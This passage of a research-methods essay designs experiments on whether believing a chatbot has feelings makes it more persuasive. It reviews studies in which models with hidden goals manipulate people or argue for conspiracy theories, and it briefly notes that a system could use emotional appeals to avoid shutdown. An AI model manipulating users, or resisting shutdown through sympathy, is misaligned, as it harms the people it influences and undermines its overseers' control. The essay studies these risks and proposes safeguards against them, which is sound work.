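If the topic is unrelated to AI, such as whether colleges should pay student-athletes, NH and NL should be equal and cancel out, so the researcher needs only the two persuasive groups. A pilot study should check this assumption, because a briefing about feelings might put people in a gentler or more suspicious mood.

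The formula also works for requests. The letters then stand for the share of people who do what the system asks, and the neutral conversation contains no request, as when Horstmann and colleagues' robot stayed silent.

### Correlations and changes of style

The simplest design is to correlate people's ratings of a chatbot's feelings with persuasion, much as Colombatto and colleagues did with advice-taking. But other differences between people could explain the correlation, and persuasion may raise perceived sentience, as it perhaps did for Lemoine. A larger sample makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but solves neither problem, and statistical adjustment helps only with differences the researchers measured.

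It is better to randomly assign people to a chatbot that expresses feelings or one that does not, because their own traits then don't determine which one they get. But the conversations themselves also differ. Kirk and colleagues tested their steered model for differences in ability on 12 standard benchmarks, covering skills such as reasoning, coding and general knowledge. At the levels of warmth used in the trial, most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's.

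Participants still drew other conclusions from the warmth. Among those whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, people with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale for seeming to remember them. People who think a chatbot remembers them may take its advice more seriously, whether or not they think it feels anything.

Steering a model to assert consciousness has a more serious version of the same problem because it changes the model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, for example, it changed how much control the models said they had over their lives. An experimenter could reduce this problem by using the steered model only for small talk before the debate and an unsteered model for the arguments.

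### Changing only the briefing

A stronger design keeps the chatbot the same and changes only what people learn about it beforehand, as Chen and colleagues did with their videos. The strictest version also gives everyone the same text to read. For example, half the participants might first read that some scientists think a chatbot has feelings, and the other half that scientists think it has none. Everyone would then read the same 300-word case for assisted dying, so its wording could not explain a difference in persuasion between the groups.

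People can't argue back when they read a fixed text, so this design would miss any effect that depends on open disagreement, like the one Tomaino found. They can argue back in a live conversation, but then the arguments vary between participants. Someone who thinks the chatbot can be hurt may write more gently, and the model may then produce milder arguments. That would be an effect of the belief, but it differs from being more receptive to the same arguments.

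Researchers can separate these two consequences by showing each finished conversation to new people, half of whom have read one briefing and half the other. Comparing people who read the same conversation shows how the belief affects receptiveness, and comparing conversations shows the effect of the changed wording. Researchers can also keep live arguments similar by giving the model a single strategy in advance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to use one preregistered strategy for persuading people to donate.

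### What people infer from a briefing

Even with a fixed text, people may conclude more from a briefing than the researchers intended. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the condition that a good briefing has to meet. Two versions of a description are information equivalent if they differ in what they lead people to believe about the feature under study, but not about background features. If Z is the version a person reads and B is a belief about a background feature, then for every person

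B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Their main example is an experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. They asked 3,080 Americans to imagine a country developing nuclear weapons, and told some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. In the basic version, people who read that it was a democracy also thought it was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be a US ally and trading partner, although the text mentioned none of this. If these people were less willing to attack, the reason might have been the supposed alliance rather than democracy.

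Dafoe and colleagues explain such inferences with a simple model in which people update their beliefs using rough knowledge of which features go together in the real world. The model predicts that briefings that describe an AI as sentient can also change people's other beliefs about it. This would explain why readers thought that a sentient Corion was more autonomous. Chatbots that talk about their feelings are often companion apps, so people might also assume that a chatbot with feelings is bad at facts. If they then took less of its advice, a researcher could mistake doubts about its competence for a reaction to its feelings.

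In pilot studies by Pauketat and colleagues, participants described sentience in terms of thinking as well as feeling, and associated it with free will and human-like intelligence. A briefing that mentions specific feelings, such as pleasure and fear, should be less likely to suggest these other traits than one that calls the AI "sentient".

Researchers can test for unwanted inferences by asking participants about features of the system that the briefing should not change their beliefs about. Dafoe and colleagues call this a placebo test. For a chatbot, these features might include the size of the company that made it, the amount of text it was trained on, and its score on a maths exam. If people who read that the chatbot has feelings also think it scored higher than other participants do, the briefing has changed more than perceived sentience.

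A good placebo question is about something that the briefing might change, that could affect persuasion, and that is not a consequence of having feelings. Trust, for example, does not meet the last condition. Perceived sentience could affect persuasion through trust, so holding trust constant would remove part of the effect.

Dafoe and colleagues also tested three ways of preventing unwanted inferences. Telling people that the scenario was general and not about a specific country made no difference. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but people still made assumptions about its wealth and religion. The most effective method was to make the feature being studied depend on chance. In that version, an officer shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either died and the army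 took over, or survived and the country stayed democratic.

A similar briefing could describe two copies of an assistant with identical training. The developer tosses a coin to choose which copy gets a component that some scientists think could produce feelings. Readers would then have little reason to think the copy with the component came from a different kind of company or had learned more facts.

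Using chance in the scenario does not remove every other difference between conditions. Dafoe and colleagues also tried a scenario in which a firm allocated childcare places by lottery, and people told they had won still viewed the firm somewhat differently from people told they had lost. The winners may have assumed that the firm offered more places. In the AI version, the extra component might simply sound advanced. The result would also apply most directly to feelings that come from a laboratory component, and people may react differently to feelings they notice themselves.

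Letting everyone use the chatbot for a neutral task before the briefing would also help, because they would have the same evidence about its intelligence and warmth and less need to guess. In a related experiment, naming the country as Iran reduced unwanted inferences without eliminating them, and Dafoe and colleagues expect this approach to work better when people know more about the real case. However, people may find a briefing about feelings harder to believe once they have formed their own impression of the chatbot.

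### Crossing sentience with warmth and competence

Researchers can also vary warmth and competence, which might be confused with perceived sentience, in a factorial design that combines every version of one feature with every version of the others. The briefing could describe the chatbot as feeling or unfeeling and as highly or moderately accurate, while the text makes the same arguments in friendly or plain language. That gives eight versions, or sixteen if each is also run with a neutral conversation. Because each participant helps to estimate the average effect of all three features, adding warmth and competence does not require three times as many people.

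Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, show that giving people information about a possible intermediate belief can identify a controlled direct effect. Here, that would be the effect of being told that the chatbot has feelings when everyone is also told that it is, say, 90% accurate. If this effect were much smaller than the effect without the accuracy figure, part of the original effect probably came from assumptions about accuracy.

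The features may also interact. In Pauketat and colleagues' largest experiment, describing Corion as either sentient or autonomous increased support for treating AI decently, but describing him as both did not increase it further. Averaging over all versions would hide this, so researchers should also report the effect of sentience at each level of the other features.

Some combinations of details may be too strange to believe. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal proceedings. People might accept a brilliant chatbot without feelings more easily than one that feels intense joy and fear but has no goals and cannot plan. A briefing that specifies more details is more likely to produce such a combination.

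### Graded doses

Researchers can test several levels of perceived sentience to check whether persuasion changes with the strength of the belief. The briefings might report expert estimates of 0%, 10%, 40% and 80% for the chance that a chatbot feels. If a small chance of suffering is enough to make people grant a small favour, as the argument about sympathy predicts, most of the increase in compliance should occur between 0% and 10%. If people have to be fairly sure, most of it should occur at the higher estimates.

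Testing several doses is most useful when rival explanations predict different dose-response curves. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that attachment and belief in AI consciousness predict different curves. But this design cannot separate perceived feeling from anything that rises with it, so researchers still need placebo tests at every dose.

### Why mediation analysis does not settle the matter

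A common shortcut is mediation analysis, which Ballot and colleagues used for perceived neutrality. To study perceived sentience this way, researchers would give people a warm or a cold chatbot and ask afterwards how much feeling they saw in it. In the simplest version, they estimate how much warmth raises this belief, called the mediator, and how strongly the belief predicts persuasion among people who had the same chatbot, then multiply the two estimates.

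The second estimate is the weak point because the experiment randomises who gets the warm chatbot, but not who sees feelings in it. Among people given the same warm chatbot, those who see more feeling may be more agreeable. The estimate is therefore, in effect, a correlation between ratings and outcomes. Acharya and colleagues make this point about asking people what they inferred from a scenario, which they say "breaks" the experimental design by introducing data that nobody randomised.

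Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, define what mediation analysis tries to estimate. For a person who receives treatment t, the indirect effect is

Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

where Y is the outcome, M(1) is the mediator's value after the treatment and M(0) is its value without it. With t as the warm chatbot, the first term is how far a person changes his mind after talking to it. The second is how far he would have done so if he had talked to the warm chatbot but seen only as much feeling in it as he would have seen in the cold one. No researcher can ever observe that second outcome.

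Mediation analysis relies on an assumption called sequential ignorability, which says that the mediator is as good as random among people with the same treatment and the same measured background. Imai and colleagues showed that, without this assumption, a single experiment with a yes-or-no mediator and outcome cannot establish even whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, accept that experiments are a better basis for studying mediation than non-experimental data, but warn that some problems remain. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, likewise conclude that randomising both the treatment and the mediator is not enough to establish mediation. As an extreme example, suppose warmth makes half of all people see feelings in a chatbot, but seeing feelings never changes how easily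 they are persuaded. The other half would be easier to persuade if they saw feelings, but warmth never makes them see any. On average, warmth makes people more likely to see feelings, and seeing feelings makes people easier to persuade, yet warmth does not make anyone easier to persuade by causing them to see feelings.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto propose designs in which researchers randomise the treatment and then nudge the mediator, the variable through which the treatment may work. With chatbots, researchers could randomly assign both a warm or cold style (the treatment) and a briefing about whether the chatbot has feelings (the nudge). The conclusions would cover only people whose beliefs respond to the briefing. The main question here, how believing that a chatbot has feelings affects persuasion, is easier to answer than how much of warmth's effect comes through that belief. Answering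 either question this way requires the briefing to affect persuasion only by changing the belief.

### The instrumental-variable ratio

When a briefing changes perceived sentience and has no other influence on persuasion, researchers can estimate the effect of each point of belief by dividing one difference by another:

effect per point of belief = difference in persuasion between briefings / difference in perceived sentience between briefings

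If a briefing raised perceived sentience by 20 points and the persuasion effect by 1 point, the ratio would be 0.05. Statisticians call the random briefing an instrumental variable. As Dafoe and colleagues explain, the method requires random assignment and assumes that one person's briefing does not affect another's answers. The briefing must also change some people's beliefs without moving other people's in the opposite direction. The hardest condition to meet is the exclusion restriction, which requires that the briefing affect persuasion only through the belief being studied. This restriction fails if the briefing also leads people to infer other things that affect persuasion.

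Kirk and colleagues' results show how misleading the ratio can be when it does fail. Warm chatbots raised reliance by 2.71 points and how conscious AI seemed by 11.01 points, and

2.71 / 11.01 = 0.25

Read literally, this means each extra point of perceived consciousness adds a quarter of a point of reliance, so a 40-point increase would add about 10 points. But the same treatment made people feel more understood, made the chatbot seem more like a friend, and probably made it more sycophantic. Any of these could increase reliance even if people didn't see more consciousness in the chatbot.

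If warmth added 1.5 points of reliance by these other means, only 1.21 points would remain for perceived consciousness, and the ratio would fall to 0.11. If it added 4 points, the ratio would be −0.12, meaning that perceived consciousness reduced reliance. The data are compatible with all three ratios. The result also depends on which belief is used. Dividing by the 4.93-point rise in the belief that AI really is conscious gives 0.55, more than twice the original ratio. Kirk and colleagues measured belief only at the end, so some of the reliance may have come before it.

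Crossing two treatments can help when each changes both beliefs, but to different degrees. Here is an invented example.

| Briefing | Perceived feeling | Perceived intelligence | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the chatbot feels | +30 | +10 | +2 |
| Says that the chatbot is highly competent | +5 | +25 | +4 |

If a is the effect of a point of perceived feeling and b the effect of a point of perceived intelligence, then

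30a + 10b = 2

5a + 25b = 4

The solution is a = 0.014 and b = 0.157. Dividing 2 by 30 would have given 0.067 for perceived feeling, nearly five times the value of a, because most of the first briefing's influence came through perceived intelligence. The method assumes that the effects are additive and that the two briefings change no other belief that affects persuasion, such as how caring the chatbot seems.

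### How many people the experiment needs

The number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here d is the difference the researchers want to detect and s is the standard deviation of the outcome. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 2 points and a standard deviation of 20, n is about 1,570 per group, or 3,140 people in total.

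The full contrast needs far more people, about 3,140 in each of the four groups, or about 12,560 in total. It combines four averages, each with its own random error, so its variance is twice that of a comparison between two groups of the same size, and the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. This makes it worth choosing a topic for which the neutral groups' averages cancel out.

A study of this size is feasible. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 people. Researchers can also recruit fewer people if they measure opinions before the conversation as well as after it. If the two measurements correlate at 0.8 and the final opinions have a standard deviation of 20, adjusting for the earlier opinions reduces the required sample by 64%, to about 1,130 people in each of the four groups.

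A sample large enough to detect a change in belief can be much too small to detect an effect on persuasion. Chen and colleagues aimed for at least 90 people per group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The 2-point difference in the example above is a tenth of a standard deviation, so detecting it with the same probability would take about 25 times as many people.

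Pauketat and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested whether sentience and autonomy interact, which also requires measuring a difference between differences. With 741 people, the interaction for treating AI decently was not significant (p = 0.10). It became significant when they roughly doubled the sample to 1,451 (p = 0.003).

### Weak treatments and disbelief

These calculations assume that the treatment changes people's beliefs enough to produce the full 2-point difference. If it changes beliefs by only a third as much as intended, and persuasion changes in proportion, the difference shrinks to 0.67 points and the experiment needs nine times as many people.

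| Strength of the treatment | Difference in persuasion | People in each of two groups | People in each of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Half | 1 point | 6,280 | 12,560 |
| One third | 0.67 points | 14,130 | 28,260 |

A weak treatment also magnifies the error from side effects. If a briefing adds 0.5 points to persuasion by changing some other belief, the instrumental-variable ratio is too high by 0.5 divided by the change in perceived sentience. The error is 0.01 per point of perceived sentience if the briefing raises perceived sentience by 50 points and 0.1 if it raises it by only 5, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

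If only half the participants believe the briefing and the rest ignore it, the average difference in persuasion halves. Excluding the disbelievers would undo the randomisation, because those excluded from the group told that the chatbot feels would mostly be sceptics, and those excluded from the group told that it feels nothing would mostly be believers. The first group would then have a larger share of believers than the second, and believers and sceptics may differ in how easily they are persuaded for reasons unrelated to the briefing.

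Researchers should compare participants by the briefing they received, whether or not they believed it, and measure disbelief separately. *Accounting for Noncompliance in Survey Experiments* (Harden, Sokhey and Runge, 2018) discusses ways to measure how many participants did not take up their assigned treatment, and what researchers can estimate with that information. If the difference in persuasion is 1 point and half the participants believed the briefing, the effect on those who believed it would be 2 points, provided it had no effect on the others. That assumption may be wrong, since a briefing that people find ridiculous could make them suspicious of everything that follows.

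Before assigning anyone to a chatbot, Kirk and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, so the exclusions could not make the groups different.

A false briefing also raises an ethical problem, because some participants may go on believing it. Researchers could avoid outright deception by showing each group quotes from real experts on one side of the debate, though this would probably change beliefs less than a flat statement that the chatbot can suffer. They would still have to tell participants afterwards that they had read only one side.

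### When participants guess the hypothesis

Demand effects occur when participants work out what the researchers expect and adjust their answers. They can distort the manipulation check, as may have happened with Chen and colleagues' companion video. They can also distort the persuasion results if participants guess they should be gentler with a chatbot that has feelings. Comparing against the neutral groups removes only the part of this distortion that is the same in both kinds of conversation.

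Careful presentation can make the hypothesis harder to guess. Pauketat and colleagues advertised their experiments as a "Social Science Study", which didn't hint at the hypothesis. Researchers could also mention feelings in a briefing alongside other facts about the chatbot, such as its release date and the languages it supports, and ask unrelated questions between the briefing and the conversation.

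Researchers can also measure how much participants' guesses about the hypothesis affect the results by telling some of them what to expect. One randomly chosen group could read that the researchers expect a chatbot with feelings to be more persuasive, another that they expect it to be less persuasive, and the rest could read nothing about the hypothesis. If even these explicit statements barely change the results, participants' own guesses are unlikely to explain the effect. If the statements change the results by 3 points, a 2-point effect among the people who read nothing would be hard to trust.

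### Equivalence tests and preregistration

To support the conclusion that perceived sentience has no effect, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest effect they would care about and test whether the data rule out anything larger. If they choose 2 points, they usually check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

With 3,140 people in each of four groups, this interval extends about 1.2 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.5 would therefore pass, but one of 1.2 would not, even though it is not significantly different from zero. An 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero would require about 3,430 people per group. Liu and colleagues' limit of 0.28 standard deviations for the American and Chinese labels would be 5.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20, so they could easily have missed a 2-point effect.

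An equivalence test is informative only if the treatment substantially changed how much feeling people saw in the chatbot, however precise the estimate. Researchers should report the limit on the persuasion effect together with this change, for example "less than 2 points for a 30-point rise in perceived sentience".

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. It matters here because perceived sentience can reasonably be measured in many ways, and a researcher who tried them all could pick the one that gave a significant result. The plan should name the main measure of belief, the main outcome, the smallest effect of interest, the rule for when to stop recruiting and the rules for excluding people. For example, Chen and colleagues decided in advance to drop anyone who spent less than 80 seconds on the questions about mental capacities. This rule and their other exclusion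 rules together removed 19 of 489 people.

Researchers can still depart from the plan if they say so. Kirk and colleagues changed how they grouped outcomes when correcting for multiple tests, then repeated the analysis with the original groups and found the same pattern. For perceived sentience, the plan should also state how much the briefing has to change belief. If researchers require a change of 20 points and get 5, they should report that the treatment failed, regardless of its effect on persuasion.

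## Adding the test to persuasion evaluations of AI models

Detecting a 2-point effect of perceived sentience takes thousands of participants, which is a lot to recruit for one test. But AI companies and government institutes already run persuasion experiments of that size. To add the test to one of them, researchers would only have to give participants a randomly assigned briefing and ask them a few more questions.

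### How researchers test persuasion now

The largest such study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word message it had written moved them by 6.1.

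Hackenburg and colleagues also found that instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the effect of a basic instruction to persuade. Giving it personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. If perceived sentience added 2 points, its effect would be nearly as large as that of the best prompting strategy they tried.

In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared six models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who spent about eight paid hours researching the issues. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average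 donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

Models can also persuade people of false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued in favour, belief rose by 23.2 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead people, and belief fell by 14 points. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, but the study did not assign trust at random, so trust may not be the cause.

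Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied harmful choices instead of opinions. In their study, 233 participants discussed hypothetical purchases or emotional problems with an assistant that either tried to help or had a hidden aim. On emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with the hidden-aim assistant and 12.8% with the helpful one. On purchases, the rate was around 60% with the hidden-aim assistant. The paper reports both 28.3% and 35.8% for the helpful assistant on purchases, but the gap between the two assistants is large with either figure.

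None of these studies appears to have measured how much feeling people saw in the model. The closest measure is a rating of human-likeness in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' typing speed and message length, the models seemed 7.5 points more human-like but persuaded people 4.2 points less. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, so the result does not show that seeming human makes a model less persuasive. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and anyone who assumed it was a human would have taken its feelings for granted.

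People cannot reliably report what influenced them, so researchers cannot rely on asking participants whether a chatbot's apparent feelings swayed them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a data task to complete with an AI coding agent. For four decisions with two defensible answers each, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

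KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the team registered its analysis plan after the first 17 analysts had started. The gap is so large, however, that the result is unlikely to depend on the choice of analysis. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) considers what the result means for human oversight of AI-assisted work. The result also matters for perceived sentience, because a model can evidently influence people a great deal without seeming to feel anything. A coding agent that discusses statistical methods gives people little reason to think about its feelings.

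### How companies and regulators treat manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for dangerous AI capabilities. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory.

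Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still treats manipulation as a form of misuse. The company runs early tests meant to alert it before a model reaches the threshold. Once a model reaches it, the company must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model publicly. It must support its judgement that the risk is acceptable with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. It must also protect the model from theft.

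These rules do not fit a case like Lemoine's very well. Nobody was misusing LaMDA to persuade him. He was also an employee talking to a system inside the company, and the framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. The framework's separate section on misalignment covers models that may act against their developers' intentions, but it tracks stealth and situational awareness, not persuasion.

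*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the experiments Google DeepMind uses to test for manipulation. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to discuss public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. They gave the model a hidden goal and sometimes told it to use manipulative tactics. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could commit to an action in principle and then commit money to it. The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so a developer cannot judge a model's influence just by counting how often it appeals to emotion.

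In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would handle the problem through its usage policies and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models agree to assess. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code and the EU's AI Act define manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

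Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so they must use small harms to stand in for large ones. Developers can still use these tests to learn whether a model becomes more persuasive when users think it has feelings. If it does, results from the model's default version would understate the risk from a companion app built on it.

### A protocol

The protocol below adds one random assignment to a standard persuasion experiment. All participants use the same model, but half read a briefing suggesting that the chatbot has feelings, and the other half read one suggesting that it has none.

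**Participants.** The study needs about 13,700 adults, based on the earlier calculation for an equivalence test. They should come from a nationally representative panel, since Prolific users see less of a mind in AI than the general public does. Regular users of companion apps would form a separate sample, because a general sample contains too few people who firmly believe that a chatbot has feelings.

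**Before the conversation**, participants rate their opinion on a policy unrelated to AI, such as banning cars from town centres. They then spend five minutes planning a week of meals with the chatbot, so that everyone has a similar first impression of it.

Both briefings give the same facts about the chatbot's accuracy, developer and training. One also quotes real experts who think such systems may feel pleasure and distress, and the other quotes experts who think such systems feel nothing. A pilot study would test whether the quotations change how much feeling people see in the chatbot by at least 20 points, without changing how accurate they think it is. If the quotations are too weak, the researchers could ask an ethics committee to approve the fictional briefing about two copies of an assistant and a coin toss.

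For half the participants, the chatbot argues for or against the policy, with the side chosen by coin flip, as in the study by Herdagdelen and colleagues. The others talk about a neutral subject. In each group, half read a fixed 300-word text and half have a live conversation of up to ten turns.

The researchers instruct the model to use only accurate information. In a study by Costello and colleagues, a similar instruction cut the share of false claims in favour of conspiracies from 22.8% to 5.9%. The researchers also tell the model not to bring up its own feelings. If a participant asks about them, the model replies that experts disagree and returns to the subject. Without this instruction, many models would deny having feelings, which would undo the briefing. Afterwards, the researchers count the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the groups in *AI out-persuades expert humans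 in text-based dialogue*, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, so even a small difference in the number of claims between the two briefings could distort the result.

**Requests.** After participants give their opinion on the policy again, the chatbot sends one more message asking them to do one of the three tasks below. A third of participants get each task, and a new random draw decides whether the message contains the appeal. Each task has about 4,570 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 8 percentage points in how many comply.

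| Outcome | What the chatbot asks for | What the participant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Real donation | Part of a £1 bonus for a children's charity | Money |
| Request on its own behalf | That its memory of the conversation be kept | One, five or ten minutes of unpaid work |
| Exception to a rule | That a file leave a fictional archive without the required second signature | A small bonus for following the rule |

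The request about memory is genuine because the researchers keep or delete the file as the participant decides. Varying the amount of work shows how much people will give up, which the experiments with Nao could not show. In the archive task, the chatbot says only that a reader has been waiting for the file all week, so it gives participants no reason to agree for the sake of its own feelings. The task is harmless because the archive does not exist, but it puts participants in a position like that of an employee whom an AI system asks to waive a safety check. People who receive no appeal can make the same choices, and in the archive task they see the same information about the reader.

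Persuasion evaluations need to measure both opinions and behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) warns that ratings of how persuasive a message seems may overestimate its real effect. Earlier work cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

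Participants then rate the chatbot's feelings, intelligence and warmth, answer the placebo questions and say whether they thought a human was typing. A randomly chosen group answers the questions about feelings before the policy conversation.

In a follow-up four weeks later, the researchers ask participants again about the policy and about the chatbot's feelings. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If perceived sentience added 3 points to the effect and those points faded at the same rate, about 1.2 would remain, too little for this study to detect reliably. The follow-up is more useful for measuring whether the overall persuasion effect lasts and whether the debriefing has corrected participants' beliefs about the chatbot.

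### How to read the results

The results below are invented. Each figure from the second column of numbers onward is the effect of perceived sentience on that outcome, minus the result for people who received no appeal.

| Pattern | Rise in perceived feeling (points) | Policy opinion (points) | Donation (pence) | Request on its own behalf (percentage points) | Rule exception (percentage points) |
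|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General influence | 30 | +3 | +8 | +15 | +10 |
| Sympathy only | 30 | 0 | 0 | +15 | 0 |
| Wariness | 30 | −3 | −8 | −9 | −10 |
| No effect | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed briefing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

General influence would mean that believing a chatbot has feelings makes people more receptive even when those feelings are irrelevant. If this belief increased opinion change in live conversations but not after the fixed text, people were probably arguing back less, and the transcripts should contain fewer objections. If it increased opinion change equally in both, greater trust would be a better explanation. A developer who found general influence should test for manipulation with the most emotional persona it allows, as well as with the default model.

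Sympathy alone would be less worrying for political persuasion, but it would still matter for control of AI systems. Someone who gives up five minutes because a chatbot may care about its memory has not necessarily been manipulated, since even a small chance of real distress could be a good reason to help. But a system could use the same appeal to avoid being shut down. A company could guard against this by leaving the shutdown decision to people who have not been talking to the system.

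If seeing feelings in a chatbot makes people warier of it, that would be evidence against removing every sign of emotion from chatbots to protect users. Researchers would first have to rule out that people were warier because the chatbot seemed less accurate or more independent.

If the briefing raises perceived feeling by 30 points and persuasion doesn't change, with narrow confidence intervals, that would suggest that believing an AI has feelings makes little difference to persuasion after a short acquaintance. The same result after a rise of only 4 points would show only that the briefing had failed to change the belief much.

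Real results are unlikely to match one row exactly. For example, perceived sentience might make people more willing to break the archive rule without changing their opinions or donations. This could mean that participants found it harder to refuse the chatbot directly but did not find its arguments more convincing. An overall score that averaged the four outcomes would hide this difference.

### Deception, debriefing and vulnerable users

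Each briefing gives only one side, so participants should learn before they leave that another group read the opposing side. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed people with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check their understanding, and a quiz would suit this study too.

Debriefing can work well for factual claims. Costello and colleagues had a model correct every false claim it had made to people, and in the first experiment average belief in the conspiracy theory fell to nearly 6 points below where it had started. Researchers can say with confidence that a conspiracy theory is false, but nobody knows how to establish whether an AI system is conscious. Telling participants that the chatbot feels nothing would therefore replace one unsupported belief with another, so the debriefing should instead explain the disagreement over whether AI systems are conscious.

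Researchers should debrief participants at once, even though this affects the follow-up. Leaving people worried about a suffering chatbot for a month would be hard to justify. An immediate debriefing also lets researchers test whether a change of opinion lasts after people learn that the briefing was one-sided.

The people most at risk are also the hardest to study. Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose physical or mental health could make them vulnerable to distress, and used only hypothetical decisions. The same precautions would be sensible here, particularly for anyone already distressed about an AI companion. But if vulnerable users are screened out, a small average effect cannot show that they are safe. Telling devoted companion users that their chatbot feels nothing could also upset them, so their briefings should be about an unfamiliar chatbot.

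Publishing the test's transcripts carries a risk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* withheld nearly all its transcripts, partly because developers could use conversations labelled with their persuasive effects to train more persuasive models. Transcripts showing which emotional appeals get people to break a rule would be at least as sensitive. Researchers could publish the ratings, outcomes and analysis code without the transcripts.

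### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Paid participants give a chatbot more attention than it would usually get. The policy conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lasted a median of 14 minutes, and many people would not choose to spend that long hearing an argument against their own view. The models' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the fundraising experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months afterward.

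Laboratory studies could also underestimate the effect of perceived sentience. Participants talk to a chatbot they have never used before, whereas someone who talks to a companion every evening may have come to believe in its feelings through their own experience, and a briefing cannot reproduce months of affection. The requests are also small, and a person who gives a chatbot five minutes would not necessarily risk a job for it, as Lemoine did.

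Records of real conversations can show how often serious influence occurs. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs that it had distorted a user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 and a user's actions in about 1 in 6,000.

Anthropic could check whether these signs are more common when users write as if Claude has feelings. But those users may differ from others in other ways, and transcripts rarely include what someone did after the chat. Researchers can use the experiment to establish whether the belief changes behaviour, and the records to check whether the situations they tested are common. The company could link the two kinds of evidence by asking a random sample of willing users whether they think Claude has feelings, then asking them a few weeks later which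 advice they had followed.

### Why simulated participants cannot replace people

Language models can play the part of users cheaply, and a false briefing won't upset them unless they can feel. But Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only when a human changes their view, so a test with simulated users is useful only to the extent that they respond as people would. Nobody yet has enough data on how perceived sentience affects persuasion to check whether they do.

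The earlier evidence on simulated people is discouraging. Kang and Kim's models nearly always matched only one of seven groups of human readers, and Yan and colleagues' results depended heavily on which model played the user. A model's trained responses about machine consciousness also carry over into the role. If it has been trained to deny that AI can feel, it may respond as a sceptic even when the instructions describe a believer.

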